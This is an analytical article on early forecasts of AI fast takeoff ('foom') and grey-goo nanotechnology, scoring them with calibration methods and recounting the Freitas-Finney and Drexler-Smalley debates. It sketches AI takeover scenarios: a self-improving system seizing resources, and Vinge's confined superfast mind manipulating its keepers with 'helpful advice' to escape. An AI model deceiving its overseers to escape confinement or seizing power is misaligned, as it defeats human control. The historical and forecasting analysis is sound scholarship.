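# Early predictions of sudden AI and nanotechnology catastrophe, and how they fared

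## What was predicted, and how an old prediction is scored

Grey goo and foom are imagined catastrophes in which someone builds a machine that starts a process too fast for anyone to respond to. The machine copies itself in grey goo, and in foom it designs a more intelligent version of itself, which then does the same. Scientists, science-fiction writers and self-taught futurists developed both ideas between the 1950s and the 2000s, and several of these people later shaped the field of AI safety. People still argue over what their early forecasts show about the field's judgement, so it is important to describe those forecasts accurately.

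Grey goo means self-copying nanomachines that spread out of control and consume living matter. The engineer K. Eric Drexler described the danger in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. The danger depends on the assembler, a proposed molecular machine that would build objects, including copies of itself, by positioning reactive molecules. An assembler that could draw energy and materials from the open environment would have the whole biosphere as raw material. Manufacturing with assemblers or molecular factories is called molecular nanotechnology, and it has little in common with the nanomaterials sold today.

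Foom is a fast takeoff in which one AI project improves itself far past everyone else. Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human ability. It is called fast or hard if it takes hours to weeks, and slow or soft if it takes years or more. The economist Robin Hanson, a critic of the idea, gives one of the clearest step-by-step accounts in *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now* (2017). In his scenario, a small team has one AI system, and both are tiny on a global scale. The team finds a big innovation in the system's architecture, which improves performance so much that the team and AI together quickly find several more. Everyone else, including rival AI teams, improves much less in the meantime. The system becomes better than the rest of the world combined at some key task, such as innovating or stealing resources, and uses that lead to take over. The whole process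 takes "hours to months".

Hanson thought this improbable and stressed how much a believer has to accept. Someone can believe that machines will soon become far smarter than people, and that a world of smart machines would innovate much faster than ours, and still reject foom. Foom also requires an initially small team to outpace everyone else combined. So rapid AI progress across many companies does not by itself confirm the prediction.

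### The people, who did not agree

The Extropians were a loose circle of technological optimists that formed around a magazine, *Extropy*, and an email list in the late 1980s and 1990s. Drexler and Christine Peterson founded the Foresight Institute in 1986 to prepare the public for nanotechnology. The Singularity Institute, founded in 2000 around Eliezer Yudkowsky's plan for a self-improving AI, later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The groups shared members, including both believers and critics. Hanson and Yudkowsky, for example, both wrote on the Extropians' list years before they debated foom in public in 2008.

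These people disagreed about whether AI would take off suddenly and about how to forecast it. J. Storrs Hall, a former president of the Foresight Institute, commented in 2016 on the blog of Luke Muehlhauser, a former head of MIRI, that Hanson's conclusion, which Hall summarized as "No AI Foom", was likely right. Some forecasters extrapolated from the steady improvement of computer hardware, while Hanson extrapolated from past rates of economic growth. In *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*, Yudkowsky (2008) objected to the idea that the economy would come to double every month whatever the next big innovation was, calling it "sheer Kurzweilian thinking", after the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who forecasts from exponential trend lines. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, written for the Singularity Institute, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010)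 suspected that AI was mainly a software problem that needed new insight and would not be solved by Moore's Law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip). A date that one member of the circle extrapolated from hardware trends is therefore not evidence of what another member expected.

### Good's intelligence explosion

The AI predictions begin with I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had broken codes at Bletchley Park in the Second World War. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, an IBM research lecture, Good (1959) said that once a machine was good enough at design, people could have it design a better one, and that an "explosion" would then "clearly occur". He left open whether the result would be utopia or extermination.

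The most quoted version came six years later, in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which opens with the line "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could design better ones still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. He called this the intelligence explosion, and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

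Good's argument gives a reason to think each machine could design a better successor, but no reason to think the successors would arrive quickly. Suppose that every redesign brings the same gain and that the first takes a year. If each later redesign takes half as long as the one before, ten of them fit into less than two years. If each takes twice as long, because the easy improvements were made first, ten of them take 1,023 years. Good's premises are compatible with both. Yudkowsky and colleagues acknowledged in 2010 that better AI speeds up AI research while diminishing returns slow it down. They judged that the speedup would probably outweigh the slowdown, partly because a glut of cheap hardware might already exist when the right software arrived, and could run many copies of it at high speed.

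Good also thought it "more probable than not" that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. He expected the machine to incorporate "vast artificial neural circuitry". That detail looks accurate today, because the leading AI systems are very large artificial neural networks.

### Vinge's window

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, gave the idea its modern name and a new date. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993) predicted that within thirty years people would have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He named four routes: computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent, large networks that "wake up" together with their users, interfaces so intimate that their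 users count as superhuman, and biological improvement of the human brain. The first three depended largely on hardware, and he based his date largely on the hardware trend.

Vinge knew that enthusiasts had been promising such things for decades, always some thirty years off. To avoid what he called a relative-time ambiguity, he gave dates: "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030." That window has four years left. He also described how the forecast could fail. If the brain had far more computing power than most researchers believed, or if the philosophical arguments against machine minds were sound, hardware progress would begin to level off in the early 2000s and nothing would ever "wake up".

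Vinge disagreed with Drexler about safety. Drexler believed that people could confine a superhuman machine with rules or physical barriers and still use its results. Vinge asked the reader to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Three years of the prisoner's planning would be about a minute and a half for the masters, and sooner or later the prisoner would think of some "helpful advice" that would incidentally open the door. The thought experiment also shows why writers in this tradition so readily predicted very short timescales. For a mind that runs a million times faster than ours, a weekend is equivalent to several thousand years. Research might not speed up by anything like that factor, because faster thinking does not make a physical experiment run faster.

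### Hours, days, or a weekend

"Foom in a weekend" is later shorthand for these forecasts. The main texts give timescales of hours, days or weeks, and often months. Vinge wondered what would happen "a month or two (or a day or two)" after the breakthrough, and said he had only analogies to offer. Yudkowsky's 2008 formula, which *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* quotes, was "a fast, local increase in capability", and by "fast" he meant weeks or hours, not years or decades. The word "foom" is onomatopoeia, and Der Spiegel (2026) traces its use among AI researchers to 2008.

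The closest thing to a dated source for the weekend is a work of fiction. The physicist Max Tegmark (2017) opened his book *Life 3.0* with a story about a secret company team and its AI, Prometheus. The magazine Nautilus published the story as *The Last Invention of Man*. The team launches Prometheus at nine on a Friday morning, when it is slightly worse than they are at programming AI systems but vastly faster. By ten it has redesigned itself once. At two in the afternoon, the fifth version far exceeds their benchmarks, and on Sunday night they end their "wild weekend" by watching an animated film that it has made. Tegmark attached no probability to the story. Even in the story, the weekend produces only a very capable program, and the business empire that follows takes months to build.

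The vagueness about speed affects scoring, because definitions of a fast takeoff differ. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) summarises the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 scheme, in which a fast takeoff takes minutes to days and a moderate one takes months to years. The community site LessWrong defines a hard takeoff as one of "minutes, days, or months". A rise to superintelligence over three months would therefore be hard by LessWrong's definition, within Hanson's range for foom, and moderate in Bostrom's scheme.

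### Dated and conditional predictions

A dated prediction is a claim that something will happen by a stated time. Anyone can check it once that time has passed, provided the event is clear enough to recognise. A conditional prediction is a claim about what will follow if something else happens first, so nobody can test it until the first event happens. In 1965, Good made one of each in a single sentence, writing that an ultraintelligent machine would probably appear before the century was out and that it would lead to an intelligence explosion. The first prediction failed, and the second remains untested.

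| Prediction | Kind | Standing in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Good: an ultraintelligent machine, more probably than not, within the twentieth century | Dated | Failed |
| Vinge: no superhuman intelligence before 2005 | Dated | Fulfilled |
| Vinge: superhuman intelligence by 2030 | Dated | Untested, window open |
| Good: an ultraintelligent machine would set off an intelligence explosion | Conditional | Untested |
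| Vinge: networks and their users may "wake up" | Neither | Too vague to score |

The fulfilled entry deserves little credit, since few people in 1993 expected superhuman machines within twelve years. The vague one is a problem for Vinge's whole forecast. He remarked that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could already "max any written intelligence test in existence". On a generous reading of "superhuman", then, the event had happened before he predicted it, so anyone scoring the forecast in 2030 will first have to choose a stricter reading for him.

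The Singularity Institute's central claim was conditional. Yudkowsky and colleagues said outright that they did not know exactly when an intelligence explosion would occur, and argued only that it might be sudden when it came. They did not predict that one would have happened by now, so its absence should not count against them, but they also get no credit for a claim that events have not yet had the chance to refute.

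It is also not always obvious when a condition has been met. Most of these claims depend on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves its own design and then uses the gain to improve it further. Der Spiegel reported in the summer of 2026 that the AI company Anthropic believed such systems had not yet been achieved but might arrive before most institutions were ready. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) applies the term both to an AI that edits its own files and to one that builds an entirely new system, and notes that AI already helps to write the code for its successors. By that broad definition, the condition is gradually being met. In 2008 Yudkowsky meant something stricter, a program able to redesign itself completely, down to the machine code and including every part of its own thinking.

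### Putting a number on a miss

When a forecaster gave a probability, the error is usually measured with the Brier score, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. The score is (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. The score for a set of forecasts is the average of their individual scores.

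Suppose somebody in 1990 gave a 70% chance to a crewed landing on Mars by 2010. No one landed, so the forecast gets a penalty of 0.7², or 0.49. A sceptic who said 10% gets 0.01, and a person who knew nothing and said 50% gets 0.25 whatever happens. If there had been a landing, the penalty would have been 0.09 for the 70% forecast and 0.81 for the sceptic's. Forecasters can also expect to do best under this rule by reporting what they believe. People who believe the chance is 70% can expect an average penalty of 0.21 if they say so, and 0.30 if they round it up to 100% to sound impressive.

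Few of the early texts give a probability to put into the formula, so the scorer has to choose one, and much of the result depends on that choice. Good's "more probable than not" means anything above 50%, so the penalty for his failed prediction is somewhere between 0.25 and 1, and nobody can say where. Vinge's "surprised" is even less precise. If he meant a 10% chance that the event would fall outside his window, his penalty will be 0.81 if 2030 passes without superhuman intelligence. If he meant 30%, it will be 0.49.

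The choice of which predictions to score matters at least as much. If a forecaster makes ten predictions at 70% and seven come true, the success rate matches the stated confidence, and the average score is 0.21, better than coin-flipping. But even if they copy every forecast accurately, a critic who collects only the three misses can report an average of 0.49 and a success rate of zero, while an admirer who collects only the seven hits can report an average of 0.09.

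Lists of failed predictions are easy to find, but by design they leave out the successful ones. They also tend to declare predictions wrong too early. *Vernor Vinge*, an entry in the anonymously compiled online archive Boys Who Cried AI, marks the 1993 prediction incorrect because Vinge wrote "within thirty years" and that deadline passed in 2023. The entry omits the range of 2005 to 2030, which Vinge added so that nobody would have to guess at the date.

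Predictions of human extinction raise a further difficulty because no one would survive to record a correct one. The lack of correct predictions therefore does not show whether the forecasters were foolish or the world was lucky, so a fair judgement has to rest on the intermediate steps they predicted and the quality of their reasoning.

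## Grey goo: the scenario, its arithmetic and its dates, 1986 to 2000

Grey goo is easier to check on paper than foom because its speed depends on quantities that engineers and ecologists can at least estimate: how long a machine takes to copy itself, how much living matter there is, and how much heat the copying gives off. Drexler described the machine and its copying time in 1986, but nobody published a systematic calculation of the danger until 2000.

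### How an assembler would work

Chemists usually make molecules by mixing ingredients and letting them collide at random. In 1981 Drexler proposed holding reactive molecules mechanically and pressing them together at a chosen spot. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) compares the assembler he developed from this idea to a ribosome, the part of a living cell that builds proteins by adding amino acids one at a time according to genetic instructions. An assembler would also follow instructions, but it would control the position and orientation of every piece it added. It could form several kinds of chemical bond by changing the tool at the tip of its arm, whereas a ribosome forms only one. The arm could also push molecules together to supply the energy for reactions that would not happen unaided.

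Drexler argued that a stiff arm could achieve such precision even though atoms vibrate constantly, because in typical structures the vibrations are only a modest fraction of the distance between atoms. But he wrote in *Engines of Creation* that assemblers "will not be able to build everything that could exist".

Freitas and Merkle reprint the book's description of the machine. A box smaller than a living cell supports a stubby arm a hundred atoms long. A device behind the box reads a tape, a long molecule with bumps that encode instructions, and conveyors bring in fuel and building material. The arm would be about fifty million times shorter than a human arm, so Drexler reasoned that it could move back and forth about fifty million times as fast. But he assumed a much slower machine that placed a million atoms a second, roughly the rate at which a fast enzyme processes molecules.

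To copy itself, the machine would need several arms, a tape reader, chemical processors and probably a simple computer. Drexler estimated the total at under 150 million atoms and then assumed a billion to leave a wide margin for error.

Nobody knew how to build any of this. George Whitesides, who chaired Harvard's chemistry department, objected that "assembler" was only a name for something people did not know how to do. Drexler's figures and the later ones for grey goo describe what an assembler would do if it existed, and are not evidence that anyone can make one.

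### The warning in *Engines of Creation*

Drexler imagined that artificial "plants" with leaves no more efficient than solar cells could outcompete real plants and fill the biosphere with inedible foliage. Tough, omnivorous artificial "bacteria" could spread like pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". He explained that such machines need not be grey or gooey, and that the name "grey goo" was meant to convey that a replicator able to obliterate life might be less inspiring than a single species of crabgrass. He concluded that "we cannot afford certain kinds of accidents with replicating assemblers."

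Drexler's warning describes what could happen and gives no date or probability. It applies only if somebody has built a replicator that can live outdoors on almost anything. Drexler wrote that dangerous replicators could easily be too tough, small and fast-spreading to stop, "at least if we make no preparation". He also proposed preparations, and Freitas and Merkle credit his book with the first discussion of safeguards for molecular-scale self-copying machines.

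The warning is therefore a conditional prediction that remains untested because nobody has built an assembler. The absence of grey goo is evidence about Drexler's dates for the assembler, but not about what a wild replicator would do.

Even so, two details of the warning can be checked by calculation. Drexler put the speed at "a matter of days", and he thought the disaster "could stem from a simple laboratory accident".

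### Sixty-nine billion machines in ten hours

The book's best-known calculation begins with one replicator floating in a bottle of chemicals. To copy itself, it must place a billion atoms, and it places a million a second, so a copy takes 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. Some bacteria reproduce about as quickly in good conditions.

Ten hours is 36,000 seconds, long enough for 36 rounds of copying at 1,000 seconds each. Each copy also makes copies, so the population doubles every round and reaches 2³⁶, or 68,719,476,736, whereas the original machine alone would make only 36 copies. Drexler wrote "over 68 billion".

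All 69 billion machines together would still be nearly invisible, weighing little more than a milligram if their average atom weighs about as much as a carbon atom. Drexler wrote that the replicators would weigh a ton in less than a day and outweigh the Earth in less than two. His arithmetic is right, since on the same assumption about atoms the times are about 18 and 38 hours.

Drexler added in the same passage that the bottle of chemicals would have run dry long before then. Doubling continues only while each new machine can get as much material and energy as its parent did. People who repeat the example without this limit turn an illustration of exponential growth into a forecast he did not make.

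A replicator that eats living things could draw on the whole biosphere instead of the contents of the bottle. At Drexler's rate of one doubling every 1,000 seconds, a single machine's descendants would match the mass of all the carbon in living things after about 29 hours. "A matter of days" is therefore consistent with that rate, but only if the machines never run short of anything, never have to travel and never overheat.

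### Freitas's limits

Robert Freitas, a research scientist at the Texas nanotechnology company Zyvex, examined those conditions one at a time in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (2000). "Ecophagy" means eating the environment, and "biovorous" machines feed on living matter.

Freitas began with the fastest case. The simplest replicator he thought plausible had about 70 million atoms and could copy itself in about 100 seconds, ten times faster than Drexler's. The world's living matter weighs about 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms and is about 23% carbon. Since the machines would consist largely of carbon, their total mass could reach at most about 23% of that weight. With continuous growth, one machine and its copies would reach that limit in about 76 copying times, or 7,600 seconds. In his conclusions, Freitas gave the theoretical minimum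 as about 10,000 seconds, or just under three hours.

Travel slows this down, because machines carried from a single release point by average winds of about 10 metres a second would need roughly a month to cover the globe. A laboratory accident would start at a single point, so it fits poorly with the "matter of days" unless jet streams or aircraft carried the machines faster. An attacker could shorten the delay by releasing them in many places. With 10,000 evenly spaced sites, the travel time falls to six hours, and with a million, to 40 minutes. Freitas concluded that dispersal alone did not rule out a very fast catastrophe.

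Scarce ingredients could also slow the copying. Drexler's published designs needed far more sulphur than living things contain, so copying might take up to 41 times as long. But a designer could choose other elements, so this limit is also weak.

Freitas relied on heat as the limit. Rearranging chemical bonds wastes energy, and he took from Drexler's technical work an estimate of about 100 megajoules for each kilogram of finished machine, roughly the heat from burning five kilograms of wood. At that rate, converting 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms of living matter releases 5 × 10²³ joules, which the planet has to radiate into space.

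A planet radiates heat in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature. In Freitas's simplified model, which leaves out greenhouse gases, sunlight alone keeps the Earth's surface at 281 kelvin (8°C). At 285 kelvin, the Earth radiates about 10¹⁶ watts more, roughly a thousand times the power that humanity generated in 2000. Dividing the total heat the goo would release by that power gives 5 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 20 months. This is Freitas's best-known figure, the time a goo would need to finish if it added no more than about 4°C of warming, which he considered near the threshold for immediate detection by climate monitoring.

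The faster the goo converted biomass, the hotter the Earth's surface would become. If the same conversion took only 10,000 seconds, it would release almost 300 times as much power as the Earth receives from the sun, and the surface would settle above 1,100 kelvin. Wood can ignite at about 500 kelvin, so the biomass would burn before the machines could convert it. The three-hour minimum is therefore incompatible with the figure of 100 megajoules per kilogram. Freitas acknowledged that almost perfectly efficient machines, wasting only 0.1 megajoules per kilogram, could complete the last doubling in as little as 1,000 seconds without boiling the environment's water, but he knew of no design that efficient.

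He also calculated a compromise case, in which the machines copied themselves every 100 seconds but warmed the surface to no more than 300 kelvin (27°C). They would reach that heat limit after converting only 0.001% of living matter, and the remaining 17 or so doublings would take about seven months.

The 20-month estimate looks too long on Freitas's own numbers. The 100 megajoules applies to each kilogram of finished machine, and he had already calculated that carbon would limit the machines to 23% of the mass of living things. Counting heat only for that mass of machines shortens the estimate to between four and five months.

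Freitas thought defenders would have time. Satellites could watch for unexplained hot spots. A goo slow enough to stay cool would take years, while plants regrew. He estimated that it might have to remove between 0.4% and 10% of the world's living matter every year just to outpace the regrowth.

Freitas's "grey dust" variant left much less time. In it, solar-powered machines multiply in the air, using carbon dioxide as raw material, until they block the sunlight. Instruments that measure sunlight would detect the dimming at about 1% of full opacity, and the sky would be fully opaque three and a half hours later. Freitas hoped that dust monitors could give earlier warning. He proposed to clear the air with a planet-wide net of carbon fibres a nanometre thick, carried by machines that could not copy themselves and launched in 88-kilogram loads from a million sites.

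Freitas disagreed with Drexler about the cause. He argued that a machine able to digest every kind of living thing would need such exacting design that it was "highly unlikely to arise solely by accident", a view Drexler came to share in 2004. Freitas therefore considered deliberate attack the more serious danger. He expected a competent attacker to let the machines multiply stealthily and begin the destruction only when there were enough of them.

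### Finney and McCluskey reply

The most searching criticism of Freitas came from people who took nanotechnology as seriously as he did. Hal Finney was a cryptographer and a regular contributor to the Extropians' email list. In a message to the list, *Freitas on Gray Goo*, Finney (2000) thanked Freitas for bringing numerical estimates to the debate but rejected his conclusion that there would be ample warning.

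He thought the 20-month scenario absurd because it described a goo that tried to consume the entire biosphere without anybody noticing. He imagined someone remarking, "Hey, we just lost New York," and being told that this was impossible because the temperature had not risen by more than four degrees. Since people would notice the goo before it finished, it would have no reason to limit its heat until the end.

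Finney also objected to the estimate of 100 megajoules per kilogram. Drexler had meant it for systems not designed to save energy, but an attacker who wanted to avoid detection would try very hard to save it. Even plants waste only about 38 megajoules for each kilogram of carbon they fix. At 10 megajoules per kilogram, the seven months shrinks to about three weeks. Finney went too far in adding that Drexler's most efficient design might finish the process in as little as 76 seconds. That figure ignores heat and assumes machines that copy themselves every second, which Freitas had called probably unachievable.

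Finney's complaint that Freitas gave the defenders mature technology and the attackers primitive technology is harder to answer. To show that defenders could cope, Freitas had described about 10²¹ tiny robots that would visit every plant and animal cell on Earth about once a year. Finney replied that this would be among the most sophisticated uses of nanotechnology imaginable, yet the attackers in the same paper could not match the efficiency of a green plant. He suspected a political motive because the Foresight Institute seemed to him to have been playing down grey goo for several years.

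Robert Bradbury, who had commented on Freitas's drafts, answered that existing sensors could already pick out very small hot spots, and that with enough monitoring people would know the same day if anyone released such machines. Finney replied the next day with the strongest argument in the exchange. An attacker could spread the seeds as fine dust over many months, until there were billions or even trillions of them across the world, and only then would they start to grow. No single spot would be hot enough to stand out. Finney calculated that by the time the whole planet had warmed by four degrees, the goo would need only six or seven more doublings to give off enough heat to bring the surface to the boiling point of water, which would take about eleven minutes at 100 seconds per doubling.

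The eleven minutes is the time the goo needs to reach that power, but the temperature would take longer to rise. Both men used an equation for a planet whose temperature has already settled. By Freitas's figure for the heat capacity of the atmosphere, the goo would need about two weeks to heat all the air to boiling point, although air trapped close to the ground would heat much sooner. The same lag would delay the global warming that Freitas wanted to use as an alarm, so it would not save the defenders. A later essay, *Nanotechnology Dangers and Defenses*, restates the danger of seeds already in position and concludes that a nanotechnological "immune system" must exist before the attack becomes possible.

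Peter McCluskey (2000), writing on another email list, Polymath, questioned whether the goo had to convert everything it destroyed. A machine could turn 10% of the nearby living matter into copies of itself and store the other 90% in a "stomach". This would still kill the forest, and the destruction could spread about ten times faster for the same heat. He suggested that the right limit was the minimum energy needed to disable living things. He also thought the goo might pump heat from its advancing edge back into areas it had already eaten, but he did not try to calculate the effect.

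The time is proportional to the heat released, so the objections are directly comparable. The table starts from Freitas's seven-month case, in which the surface stays at 27°C.

| Heat per kilogram of machine | Share of living matter turned into machines | Time under the heat limit |
|---|---|---|
| 100 MJ (Freitas) | All | About 7 months |
| 100 MJ | 23%, the carbon limit | 7 to 8 weeks |
| 100 MJ | 10% (McCluskey) | About 3 weeks |
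| 10 MJ (Finney) | All | About 3 weeks |
| 10 MJ | 10% | About 2 days |
| 0.1 MJ (Drexler's theoretical figure) | All | About 6 hours |

Accepting both Finney's efficiency and McCluskey's stomach brings the estimate back to Drexler's "matter of days". Freitas showed that waste heat limits the speed of goo and that primitive, wasteful goo would be slow, but not that all goo would be, because the speed depends on the efficiency of machines that nobody had built.

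McCluskey and Finney both thought Freitas had overstated the importance of detection. McCluskey pointed out that early detection is not enough to prevent serious harm from AIDS, wildfires or military invasions. He saw no obvious reason to expect containment technology to improve faster than attack technology.

### Dates for the assembler

Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986) was more tentative about its timeline than the usual account suggests. In a passage on medicine, Drexler wrote that someone aged thirty in 1986 could look forward, "at least tentatively", to living until medicine overtook ageing. McCluskey's blog post *Drexler's Nanotech Forecast* (2022) gives the usual account, that the book promised molecular assemblers in thirty years, by 2016. The roboticist Hans Moravec, who reviewed the book when it came out, understood Drexler's estimate to be "under fifty years", which puts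 the deadline at 2036.

Drexler disliked questions about dates. At a US Senate hearing in 1992, Al Gore asked him what to expect by 2010 if nanotechnology received the kind of support biotechnology had been getting. Drexler replied that he knew how to calculate how molecular machinery would behave, but not how fast a research programme would progress. He then gave his usual answer, that fifteen years "would not be surprising" for major, large-scale applications. A year later he told *Wired* that trends in miniaturisation pointed to "remarkable results around 2015", when devices would shrink to molecular size and a million supercomputers of the day could fit in a pocket. Elon University keeps the full statement in its database of predictions.

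The most specific forecasts date from 1995, when seven Extropians, including Drexler and the computer scientist Nick Szabo, gave their best estimates for a list of future technologies, including indefinite lifespans and self-reproducing machines that eat asteroids. Tabarrok (2023), in *A Double Feature on The Extropians*, announced a retrospective on these forecasts. Drexler came last of the seven. He had expected complete assemblers by 2026, along with the revival of people frozen after death, the uploading of human minds into computers and a substantial part of the economy away from Earth. Yudkowsky began publishing his own nanotechnology dates soon after the 1995 forecasts.

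| Year | What Drexler forecast | Date implied | Standing in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | Assemblers, in about thirty years on the usual reading | 2016 | Failed |
| 1992 | Major applications within fifteen years "would not be surprising" | 2007 | Missed, but too hedged to count as a failure |
| 1993 | "Remarkable results" from devices of molecular size | About 2015 | Too vague to score as a whole |
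| 1995 | Complete assemblers | 2026 | Failed, barring a surprise this month |

Drexler's last place is weaker evidence against him than it seems. The forecasters gave dates without probabilities, so nobody can compute a Brier score, and nobody can measure how far off a date is until the event happens. If Drexler said 2026, another forecaster said 2100 and assemblers arrive in 2040, Drexler will have been much closer. Until they arrive, comparing the dates with the calendar will always rank the most optimistic forecaster last. Drexler's defenders make a similar point, that if everything on his list arrived within another thirty years, he would have been wrong by only a factor of two. That is fair, but it gives him credit for things that have not happened yet. His claim that these things would exist by now can be scored today, and it was badly wrong on every item.

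Drexler also correctly predicted in *Engines of Creation* that a worldwide hypertext system would emerge within about a decade. By 1996, the World Wide Web was spreading fast.

McCluskey attributes the missed date to Drexler's unstated assumption that at least one government could still run projects like the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, or the Apollo Moon landings. McCluskey now thinks that the United States had this ability only from about 1940 to 1969. Private investors were unlikely to fill the gap, because the research might take ten to twenty years and the first assemblers would help competitors to build better ones. The explanation is plausible, but it assumes that assemblers were feasible and that only money and organisation were lacking, which chemists such as Whitesides doubted. It also does little to excuse the forecast, because predicting a date includes predicting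 that someone will fund the work.

### Joy takes the fear to a wide public

Grey goo worried mostly nanotechnology enthusiasts and science fiction readers until April 2000, when *Wired* published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" by Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Joy grouped nanotechnology with genetic engineering and robotics because all three could produce things that copy themselves. He argued that one self-copying machine can become many, whereas a bomb explodes only once. He also argued that small groups might be able to create the new dangers with little more than knowledge, while nuclear weapons had required rare materials and large installations. He quoted Drexler's passage on grey goo and called for "relinquishment", meaning giving up the most dangerous technologies and limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

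Joy's essay had force because of who wrote it; it added no new calculation of how fast grey goo could spread. Tenner (2001), in *Nanotechnology and unintended consequences*, observed that new technology had always inspired both utopian and catastrophic visions, but that the alarm "among the leaders of change" was new.

A chapter in *The Invisible Future* replied to Joy by recalling the early promises about atomic energy. Enthusiasts had expected fuel at "zero cost" and a world without classes, cities or nations. Those promises are a good reason to distrust predictions of how a technology will remake society, whether for better or worse. They have less bearing on grey goo, where the dispute was about physics and engineering.

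The nanotechnologists answered on those grounds. Merkle, who also worked on assembler designs, responded to Joy at a Stanford symposium on 1 April, and Freitas cited Joy's essay as one of the discussions that had made a quantitative study necessary. Freitas proposed a much narrower form of relinquishment than Joy's. He wanted an immediate international moratorium on building artificial replicators that could forage for themselves, but would allow other nanotechnology work to continue, including software simulations, which he considered essential preparation for defence.

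## What became of assemblers and grey goo, 2000 to 2026

After Joy's essay, the best-known attack on the idea of assemblers came from Richard Smalley, a Rice University chemist who had won a Nobel Prize in 1996 for discovering fullerenes, hollow cages of carbon atoms. Smalley was a leading advocate of a national nanotechnology research programme, and he feared that frightening stories would reduce public support for it. He also thought the stories were wrong, because he believed assemblers were physically impossible.

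### The Drexler-Smalley exchange

Smalley published two objections to assemblers in *Scientific American* in 2001. An assembler that built with single atoms would have to control both the atom it was placing and the neighbouring atoms involved in the reaction. Smalley thought this would take several "fingers", which would be too fat to fit into the space because they are also made of atoms. The fingers would also be too sticky, because an atom bonded to one firmly enough to be carried might not come off.

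Drexler answered in an open letter. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) presented it with three further letters in the magazine *Chemical & Engineering News*. Drexler wrote that he had never proposed such fingers. Since 1981 he had proposed positioning whole reactive molecules. Their atoms stay bonded to their neighbours, so nothing else needs to hold them. He pointed out that enzymes and ribosomes have no fingers either.

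Smalley agreed that enzymes do precise chemistry, but asked where an assembler would get them. He argued that enzymes work only in water, so a machine that depended on them could not make anything unstable in water. Living things, he noted, cannot make steel, copper or a crystal of silicon. If Drexler meant an enzyme-like chemistry without water, Smalley wanted him to describe it, because he was relying on a field that had "eluded us for centuries".

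Drexler replied that his factories would contain no enzymes. Conveyors and positioning devices would bring molecules together in a dry environment and keep them away from anything else they might react with. He expected at least a million steps a second, as reliable as the switching in a computer. If two molecules gave the wrong product, the designer would have to change the conditions or choose a different product.

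In his last letter, Smalley compared this to making a boy and a girl fall in love by pushing them together. Pushing molecules together would cause a reaction, but usually the wrong one, and he thought the reactions that would work reliably must make "a very, very short list". He also told Drexler, "You and people around you have scared our children." He had recently spoken to about 700 schoolchildren near Houston and read thirty of their essays. Nearly half assumed that self-copying nanobots were possible, and most were deeply worried about them.

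Smalley first argued against a machine that Drexler had not proposed. After Drexler pointed this out, Smalley largely switched to arguing that controlled chemistry needs water. Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology* reprints a June 2004 letter in which Drexler said he had heard of scientists who shared Smalley's conclusion, but of none who would endorse that claim about water.

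Scientists who doubted Drexler's programme were also unimpressed by Smalley's critique of it. Nick Beckstead collected some of their views in *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, a 2015 GiveWell review for the Open Philanthropy Project. The physicist Richard Jones did not think Smalley had delivered the "killer blow" that sceptics hoped for. Philip Moriarty, a Nottingham physicist who moves single atoms in his research, said Smalley had misunderstood key parts of the proposal. But Moriarty did not believe Drexler's method would work for most materials.

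Drexler's weakness was that he had calculations but no experiments. He predicted computer-like reliability for reactions that nobody had yet carried out in this way. Kurzweil (2003), in *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly*, nevertheless took his side and predicted that by the 2020s molecular assembly would provide tools to fight poverty, overcome disease and clean up the environment.

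### A factory instead of a swarm

In his reply to Smalley, Drexler had already replaced the free-roaming assembler of 1986 with a desktop factory. In June 2004, he and Chris Phoenix, research director of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, explained what this change meant for grey goo in the paper "Safe Exponential Manufacturing".

A machine that copies itself outdoors has to carry everything it needs. Phoenix later listed the parts for GiveWell: a miniature mobile factory, a mobile plant for processing raw material, a system for harvesting that material and a small, efficient computer, all in a body too small to clean up easily. A machine fixed in place inside a factory needs almost none of this, because it does one job and the factory supplies it with prepared chemicals, power and instructions. If it broke loose, it would lose those supplies and stop working.

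Such a factory would also be easier to build, so an engineer would have no commercial reason to make a wild replicator. In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler (2004) wrote that systems that do not copy themselves were simpler and more efficient for molecular manufacturing, and that talk of grey goo had diverted attention from serious issues such as strategic competition. He still held that the laws of physics permit runaway replicators, but he no longer believed that anyone would make one by accident or on the way to something useful.

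The proposal still included exponential growth, however. Drexler told GiveWell in 2015 that, given enough energy and cooling, a factory about a metre across could make the parts for a second one in about 1,000 seconds. This is the same copying time he gave for his replicator in the bottle in 1986. Unlike the replicator, the factories need to be supplied by people, who can stop doing so.

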